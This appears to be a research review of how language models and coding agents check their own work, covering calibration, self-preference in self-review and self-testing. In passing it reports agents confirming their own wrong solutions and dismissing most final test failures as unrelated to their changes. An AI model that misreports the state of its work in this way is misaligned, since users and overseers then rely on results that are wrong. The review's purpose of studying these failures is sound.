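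The model's forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a chance of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and some had related proofs. But a mathematician could reasonably have used the ranking to decide which problems to try first, while ignoring the percentages.

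On other tasks, models' confidence does not even reliably rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models judged the ages of writers. Fable 5's confidence correlated only weakly with being right (0.12), and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not correlate at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were overconfident by 16 and 18 points when they judged whether texts contained hallucinations. Among the specialised judging models in the same study, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%. Calibration measured on one task is therefore a poor predictor of calibration on another.

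### Scores that mix calibration with accuracy

Some headline scores for calibration also depend on how often the model is right. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)². Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

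(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A model gets its lowest expected score by stating q, so the score rewards honest reporting. But the expected score still includes q(1 − q) when calibration is perfect, and this term shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, because it was often highly confident in wrong answers. The best models also recognised when they could not know the answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They usually stated about 25% confidence on these questions, though they were right somewhat more often.

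On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration errors exceeded 80 points when the test first appeared. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top ten entries that report calibration error now range from 20 to 57 points. Higher accuracy alone explains part of that improvement. A model that always states 90% confidence is 80 points off if it gets 10% of answers right, but 40 points off if it gets half right. The leading entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points, about what a model with that accuracy would get by always stating 94% confidence. The second entry has a lower accuracy, 46.5%, but an error of 20 points, so its confidence is much more informative.

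A more practical test is what a model does when it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions and lets models decline. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer, a hallucination rate of over 50%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. Newer models don't always do better on this measure. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored better overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%.

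Training can directly improve how well models judge their own answers. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to assess their own reasoning and end with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Part of the reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence as a probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this part was highest when a model stated its real chance of being right. The researchers report a 42.4% gain on their reliability measures, with similar accuracy. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at doing so. Both studies used small models, and both methods need training problems with known answers.

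### Errors that a model holds consistently

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It gives "Sydney" a high probability, reports 98% confidence and repeats the answer in all 20 samples. When asked to verify the answer, it checks "Sydney" against the same mistaken association and confirms it. If the model has also correctly learned that Paris is the capital of France, all these signals may look the same for both answers, in which case no threshold can separate the wrong answer from the right one.

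Good calibration isn't enough for a model to detect its own errors, because a stated confidence of 95% doesn't show which five answers in every hundred are wrong. In Sánchez's test, the six models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers when noise surrounded the evidence. The share falls to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that accepts more answer formats.

A model's activations could help detect errors in some of these cases. Kumaran and colleagues cite research by Orgad and colleagues (2024) in which models encoded the right answer internally while consistently producing a wrong one. A probe might detect this conflict, but it would rely on outside information if it were trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The conflict also wouldn't exist if the model had never learned the right answer, such as that Australia's capital is Canberra.

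Asking several models helps only if their errors differ. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four models classify rules by whether a fixed program could check them or applying them required judgement. When all four agreed that a program could check a rule, they were right 97% of the time for regulatory text and 83% of the time for an AI agent's operating rules. The models' individual errors ran in opposite directions on the regulatory text, but all four tended to make the same mistake on the operating rules.

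## Why models judge their own work leniently

Gemma accepted its own wrong answers to trivia questions more often than it accepted another model's. This does not prove favouritism, because the two sets contained different errors, and Gemma's own may have been harder for it to spot. A cleaner experiment keeps the error the same and changes only whose work it appears to be. If a model corrects the error less often when the work appears to be its own, the difficulty of the error can't be the reason.

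Chat software makes this experiment easy. Hidden markers divide a conversation into turns and label each one as the user's or the model's. A developer can insert text the model never produced into the model's turn, and the model continues from there.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the answer to 1 + 1. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the words "The answer is 3" were in the user's message, but when the same words were in its own turn, it ended the turn without correcting them.

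Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own output rather than in the user's message, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The test sets contained 286 trivial tasks, 1,313 school maths solutions with a planted reasoning error, and 448 maths solutions with real errors by language models. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

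Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but did not do so without the added word.

Tsui's explanation is that the models saw almost no corrections during fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates sample answers. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. This reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the school maths set, its accuracy when the error was in its own turn rose from less than 3% to 36%, although nearly all the new examples were about other subjects. Reasoning models showed little or no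 blind spot.

Tsui also looked for the effect in the models' activations. In two small models, shifting the activations along the average difference between the two versions made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

These results are weaker evidence about everyday errors than the 64.5% suggests. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so the result for "Wait" doesn't show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct one. The two versions also differ in more than apparent authorship, because a model is expected to reply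 to a user's message but can stop after stating its own answer.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, dealt with that last problem by telling the model to audit its work in every version of the test. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and, in some versions, repeated it in a user message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these repeats significantly increased how often the model identified the step as wrong. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never caught the error when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but caught it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. Repeating the step inside the reasoning had little effect on the model tested, so the extra copy alone does not explain the gain.

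However, the final answers hardly became more accurate. The models often worked out the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. For these problems, the outside label mainly affected whether the model reported the mistake. That still matters to a user who reads the working and would otherwise find two conflicting values with no explanation. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the step when it wasn't prompted to check.

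### Rating one's own code

Coding agents often review their own changes before a person sees them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software problems from SWE-bench and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's own tests then showed which patches worked. The model gave its rating in one of three places:

- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message
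- in the next turn of a conversation where the patch was in the model's previous turn
- in the same turn in which it wrote the patch

All ten models in the study rated self-attributed work more favourably, though not on every task. In the code-correctness test, ratings from a new conversation separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 for ratings in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. In other words, the chance that a broken patch outranked a working one rose from about 1% in a new conversation to 11% in the same turn, because the models raised their ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones. These AUROCs appear to describe one model rather than all ten, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

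The rater's AUROC stayed at 0.99 on code it had not written, even when that code appeared in its own turn. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored patches from another model could therefore miss the agent's leniency toward its own code.

Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its rating. In a new conversation, ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues ran both checks on ratings of security risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about ratings of correctness.

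In the planted-error studies, Tsui and Chen found large effects from text that the models had not written, but Khullar and colleagues found almost none in their code-correctness test. The tasks may explain the difference. A request to rate a particular patch directs the model to that patch, whereas Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves unprompted, and Chen's had to find one false step among several. The leniency that remains in the rating task is towards text that the model did write.

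### Leniency without a shared conversation

*Verification Mirage* shows that a new conversation doesn't remove all of the leniency. In that study, six open-weight models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images such as X-rays. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model wrote them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

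All six models were more lenient towards their own errors, but by widely varying amounts. Lingshu-7B's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 times as high when the error was its own, the smallest increase, and MedGemma's were 8.5 times as high, the largest. A judge that accepted half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the lower ratio and 90% at the higher.

The researchers then checked whether the models favoured all their own answers, right or wrong. In a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers, but they favoured their own wrong answers more, by an average of 7 percentage points. For three of the six models, the difference was too small or uncertain to be clear.

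### Three explanations

These experiments suggest that several different causes can make a model lenient towards its own work.

**Commitment to earlier text.** Seeing its earlier answer can make a model more likely to stand by it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice supposedly from another model and asked for a final choice. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". The effect vanished when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

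A model may give higher marks to text that resembles what it would write. Researchers measure this familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each word of a text, as it tends to be for the model's own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that were highly familiar to the judging model and still found some preference for the model's own work, so perplexity doesn't fully explain the bias. The measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a health test. The preference was also stronger when the judging model recognised the text as its own.

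Much of what looks like self-preference may come from the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. A judge that cannot solve a problem will struggle to reject any plausible answer to it, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that this uncertainty accounts for about 90% of measured self-preference.

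A model can miss its own error because it lacks the same knowledge when checking as it did when answering. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, it will accept "Sydney" no matter who wrote it. *Verification Mirage* retested models on questions they had got wrong, without showing them their first answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it, and only about 8% of the new answers were correct. Neither commitment to an earlier answer nor a preference for familiar wording explains why a model would repeat a mistake it can't see.

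The three causes can operate together, but they predict different results from the two usual remedies:

| Cause | Review in a fresh conversation | Review by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to earlier text | Should help | Should help |
| Familiar style | Little effect | Should help, but less if the models are similar |
| Missing knowledge | Little effect | Helps only if the other model has the knowledge |

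### Starting a fresh conversation

A fresh conversation is the easier remedy, since the user only has to paste the answer into a new chat. Khullar and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that this helps, because they compared ratings of the same model's code and used software tests to decide which patches worked. Chain-of-Verification benefits similarly from hiding the draft while the model checks its facts.

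A model's earlier replies can also interfere with later work. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared attempts at the same tasks with and without the model's own replies in the conversation. In 34 cases the model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in 5 it succeeded only with them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that errors in one reply can spread to later ones, and that replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved quality, so a user may not lose much by starting again.

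*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no clear benefit from reviewing work in a fresh session rather than the original one. The study used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews had an F1 score of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its reports that match a planted error.

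This result is weak evidence against fresh conversations because the data have serious problems. The same-model reviews have no raw output to check them against. Song excluded one run from the original-session condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The fresh-session reviewers also did not see the original request, so the two conditions differed in more than the conversation. In one run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the marking program looked for Korean keywords, which may have lowered their scores.

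The design was also unlikely to reveal much leniency. The errors had been planted in separate sessions, so the model reviewing in the original session had not made them in that session. In the code-rating study, leniency nearly disappeared when the rater had not written the code. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports a clearer result from the same reviews, with a fresh session scoring 28.6% and a second review in the original session scoring 21.7%. But this comparison relies on the same unverified records.

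### Asking another model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide much stronger evidence on changing the reviewer. They studied 37 open-weight models on nine tests and measured how much each reviewer would improve the answers of each answering model. In their procedure, a model keeps producing answers until the reviewer accepts one. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the reviewer's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The gain is therefore

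gain = precision − accuracy without review

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers. If the reviewer also accepts half of the wrong ones, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20), or 73%, of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 63% and the gain to about 3 points. Leniency towards wrong answers can cancel most of the benefit of a review even if the reviewer rarely rejects a right answer.

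Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models reviewed their own answers, larger gains when they reviewed answers from other models in the same family, and the largest when they reviewed answers from models in other families. Even among models from different families, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from reviewing their own answers. The researchers suggest this is partly because newer reasoning models already check their work as they write it.

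Reviews helped most with logic puzzles and maths, and less with questions that rely on recalled facts, where a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

Review by a different model can work better or worse than self-review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed their tests rose by 18.1 percentage points after review by Claude Opus 4.7 and by 12.9 after self-review. Claude's self-review fixed three of its own programs and broke three, and GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs significantly worse. A developer with a strong model and a weaker one may therefore do best to leave the strong model's work alone, unless the reviewer rarely breaks correct programs.

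Changing the reviewer does not make the review strict either. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Every combination of model and reasoning effort wrongly accepted far more patches than it wrongly rejected, and every model's false approval rate stayed between 45% and 78%.

### Combining the two, and what neither can fix

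A developer can also combine both kinds of review. In Song's experiment, one fresh-session review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. The gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining two models. Its size is also uncertain, because the original model's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% versus 42.7% comparison includes the best of them.

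Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer wrongly, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are generally accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove shared errors, which cannot be detected by looking for disagreement between the models.

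*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

If missing knowledge is the cause, a review needs evidence that the first attempt did not use. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can still usefully check its own work if it looks up a source, compares several attempts or focuses on one disputed claim.

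*Verification Mirage* tested a version of this that needs no outside source. When a model accepts an answer, it answers the question again without seeing that answer. It then writes a neutral question about how the two answers differ, such as which lung contains a shadow, and examines the image given only that question. Finally, it matches its written observation to one of the two answers without knowing which was the original. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%. The model also rejected more right answers, but the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers still rose from about 56% to 61%, where 50% is chance.

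The researchers also used the method to guide five rounds of revision. The models' accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking but was almost unchanged, at 41.3%, with the narrower checks. The method therefore kept revision from making the answers less accurate, but did not make them more accurate.

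## Self-checking in reasoning models and coding agents

Prompts such as "Verify whether your answer is correct" add a check after a model has answered. Reasoning models also check themselves without being asked. Developers train them largely on problems with known answers, rewarding long reasoning that reaches the correct answer, and the models learn to write phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check" as they work. Coding agents can also get external feedback by running a program.

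### Checks after the first answer

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of four open-weight models on maths problems into steps and had GPT-5 label each one. Often a third or more of the steps commented on the reasoning itself. These included "rethinks", in which the model changed its approach, and "rechecks", in which it tested a result it already had. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

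In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one stated answer and the next as a reflection, and used a program to check whether each answer was right.

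Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure includes checks of right answers, so it doesn't measure how often models fix their errors. Suppose a model initially gets 80 of 100 problems right and checks every answer five times. If it corrects a quarter of its 20 errors, only 5 of its 500 checks, or 1%, lead to a correction, yet its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. A model that is usually right should mostly confirm its answers, but it also confirms some wrong ones.

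When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, before it could check its work further, it used 29.9% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The later checks therefore cut the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth, although some of the difference may come from the stopping program, which could mistake an intermediate result for an answer. That improvement may justify the extra tokens for an important calculation but not for a casual one.

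The models also checked more on easier problems. On MATH500, the easiest set, they reached a first answer early and then restated it several times. On problems from AIME, a hard school competition, they used more of their reasoning to reach a first answer. Long and colleagues also found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH500. Repeated double-checking therefore gives users little reason to think that the problem was hard or that the answer has become more reliable.

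A self-check can also confirm a wrong answer. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a model's work on a problem that asks how many ways 3 maths books and 5 English books can be arranged on a shelf if each subject must stay together. At one point the model writes 6 × 3! × 5! = 4320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is correct, so repeating it would not reveal the error, which is in the 6. That factor counts every position for the block of maths books, including those that split the English books in two. Only two positions keep both subjects together, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1440.

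The same researchers blocked the word "wait" wherever a model gave it a low probability, which tended to be where the model was about to reaffirm something. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no loss of accuracy, which indicates that many of the checks were unnecessary.

### Checks before the first answer

Checking may still help while the model is working towards an answer. Kang and colleagues count only what comes after the first stated answer, so the benefit of catching a slip before then appears as a more accurate first answer.

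Small improvements of this kind add up over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and any uncorrected error makes the answer wrong. The chance of a right answer is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the model checks every step and repairs half of its errors, about one check in a hundred corrects an error. Each step is then 99% reliable, and the chance of a right answer rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

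This calculation assumes that checking never makes a correct step wrong. A model that often "corrects" good steps could end up less accurate. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves more generally that checking each step raises accuracy as long as the checker's error rates stay within certain bounds. The checker does not have to be strong.

Experiments also show directly that models can repair mistakes partway through their reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted errors into a model's working and let it continue. The model fixed the error without a follow-up prompt in 27% of cases. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer after such an insertion. The inserted errors can be crude, such as an abrupt statement that the answer is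 "clearly" one of the options, so these results may not apply to the subtler mistakes that models make themselves.

Training on text with more checking also helps, but mainly by improving first answers. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off after its first, second, and so on up to its sixth appearance. They fine-tuned two small models on each set, keeping the total amount of training text the same. The models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suggest that each extra check shows the model another way to solve the problem.

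Choosing examples in which the model had corrected itself did not help either. The researchers varied the share of such examples from 0% to 100%, and models fine-tuned only on them were no better at correcting themselves than models fine-tuned on none. In every version, the answer after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning also did little for self-correction. It raised the first-answer accuracy of two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.3 points or less.

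### An open-ended task

Maths problems suit self-checking because they have one right answer. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) instead tested eight models on a task with many possible answers but firm rules. The models had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models could not copy questions already in the test.

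Three language models judged the questions. The model under test then had to explain each failure, write itself advice and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. The setup made the task easier, since the models were told which questions had failed and never had to revise a valid one. Retrying without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a figure of 74.7%, but the models repeated themselves more than that, even after describing what had gone wrong. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the test. On the retry, the model mentioned the rule against copying, made the same claim and produced the same riddle.

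Weatherhead and colleagues found no advantage for reasoning models. Calculated from the pass rates they list for each model, the average gain was about 22 points for both groups, the five reasoning models and the three others. The models date from 2025, the study covers a single task, and human reviewers agreed only moderately with the automated judges. But the lily-pad case shows that a model can state a rule without applying it. To apply the rule, the model had to compare its riddle with the test questions. The researchers recommend leaving such comparisons to a separate program or a person.

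### What a test adds

A coding agent can discover a mistake it did not suspect by running the program and seeing it crash. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small code models, found that the useful part of feedback was the list of failures from running the code. Rereading the faulty code or criticising it in words did not provide the same signal.

Feedback helps a model only if the model can act on it. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models did better when they started over than when they tried to repair a program after seeing the test output. Running code also doesn't always give an agent useful information. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined 164 runs in which the coding agent Claude Code tried to reproduce a reported bug, and classified only 80 of the results as ones the agent could act on.

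It also matters who wrote the test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a project's existing tests, in which human developers recorded what the software should do, from tests that the agent writes for itself. Running either kind shows accurately whether the program gave the expected result, but in the agent's own tests, the expected result comes from the same model that wrote the program.

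### Ten agents at the command line

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* measured each stage of this process for ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model attempted every task three times. The software around the models did not prompt them to test their work.

To judge a check, the researchers needed to know whether the work was right at the moment the agent checked it. They found out in three steps:

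1. Three language models read the record of each attempt, without seeing its final score, and marked the command after which a complete solution first existed. They also classified the agent's first round of checks on that solution as exposing an error, exposing none or giving no usable result.
2. The researchers started a fresh copy of the task and replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point.
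3. They ran the official tests on the result.

In one attempt, for example, the agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It ran the proof checker on its first complete proof, and the checker rejected line 13. The agent then replaced the faulty step and reran the checker, which accepted the proof. The replay confirmed that the first version was wrong, and the final version passed the official tests.

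| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error signals that were correct | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

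The agents almost always checked their solutions. When a check reported an error, there nearly always was one, but barely half of the solutions that passed were correct.

The last point can seem odd for a check that passes 90% of right solutions and catches 61% of wrong ones. Take 100 first solutions, of which 40 are right:

| | Check finds no error | Check finds an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
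| Right solutions | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong solutions | 23 | 37 | 60 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

Of the 59 solutions that pass, 36 are right, or 61%. The ten agents started lower, averaging 31.9% of first solutions right, and at that level about 52% of the solutions that pass the same check would be right. If 90% of first solutions were right, about 95% of those that pass would be, so a pass is reassuring mainly when the work was probably right anyway.

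Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 exposed an error in 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69.8%, probably because the smaller model makes more obvious mistakes, such as writing programs that crash. However, GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of the errors it detected, compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Despite these weaknesses, the agents' average accuracy rose by 25.4 points, from 31.9% on their first complete solution to 57.3% on their last, and every model gained at least 14.6 points. Judging by the rates for each model, roughly three-quarters of the average gain came from repairing errors exposed in the first round of checks. Most of the rest probably came from later rounds, which the 61.4% detection rate excludes.

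This is many times the gain that reasoning models got from rereading their reasoning, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. An agent that can test its program has less reason to get the first version right, so some of these "first solutions" were closer to drafts. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 attempts that people reviewed, the three judging models got the full set of labels right 77% to 87% of the time.

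### Why wrong code passes

A check is least informative when the agent decides that it has finished. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each had to build a software feature in 2 to 10 stages, extending its own earlier code each time. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

Stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7% of the time when the last of the agent's own tests passed, and 45.2% of the time when it failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two rates were nearly the same, at 68.6% and 68.1%.

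These results are consistent with error signals being much more useful on TerminalBench, because the earlier study looked at the first round of checks, when the obvious mistakes were still present. An agent then keeps working until its tests pass, so the mistakes left at the end are mostly ones those tests cannot detect. Agents dismissed 87.5% of the final failures as unrelated to their changes or already present before them. They had run the same test on the original code, which would have settled the question, in only 23 of those 321 cases.

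Missed errors then spread to later stages. A stage passed its tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6% of the time if it had failed. The agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection was the main obstacle on these tasks. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages but completing only 49.3% of whole features.

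In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked for the causes of errors in 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code. The tasks came from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The three causes below can occur together. To illustrate them with a simpler program, suppose an agent writes code to identify leap years but omits the rule that excludes 1900.

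- **Too few cases.** The agent tests 2023 and 2024 but no century year. Inadequate coverage of this kind appeared in 73.1% of the runs.
- **Generic checks.** The agent confirms that the program always answers yes or no, which a wrong program does as well. Agents relied on such checks in 70.3% of the runs.
- **A shared mistake.** The agent tests 1900 and expects the answer yes. The test and the program agree because both contain the same error, as in 28.5% of the runs.

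More tests would help with the first cause if the agent chose the right cases, but it often doesn't. *VerifierBench* (2026), in which agents wrote programs to check other solutions, describes "confirmatory self-testing". Of 16 checking programs with unjustified restrictions, 8 had self-tests that used only solutions the restrictions allowed, so more tests of the same kind would also have passed.

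When code and its tests share a mistake, a second reading of the task is needed to catch it. Hamdi and colleagues assigned the code to one agent and the tests to another. They ran each task five times and estimated how often three attempts in a row would all succeed. The estimate was 88.8% for the pair and at most 78.8% for any single agent. They call the result exploratory. It is consistent with models' leniency towards their own code, but two agents can still misread a task in the same way.

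*REAgent* (2026) reports that even imperfect tests can substantially improve an agent's results. Only 13% of the tests that models wrote without special guidance were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug and passed after the official fix was applied. A more careful method raised the average to between 23% and 46%, and the share of correct tests increased with more iterations.

### Training a model to correct itself

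An obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it on examples of self-correction. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports a test of this approach with Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of maths problems. Without this training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it was asked to look for errors and try again. The accuracy of the best version trained on examples rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

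The team found two reasons for the poor results. First, the examples contained mistakes from an earlier version of the model, so the trained model became better at correcting those but worse at correcting the different mistakes it now made. Second, the model tended to leave its answers unchanged, since a good first answer followed by no change scores well in training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure with artificial mistakes, even when they covered a wide range of plausible errors.

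The team's own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts that the model produces during training. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were. This stops it from simply moving all the improvement into the first attempt. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

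bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

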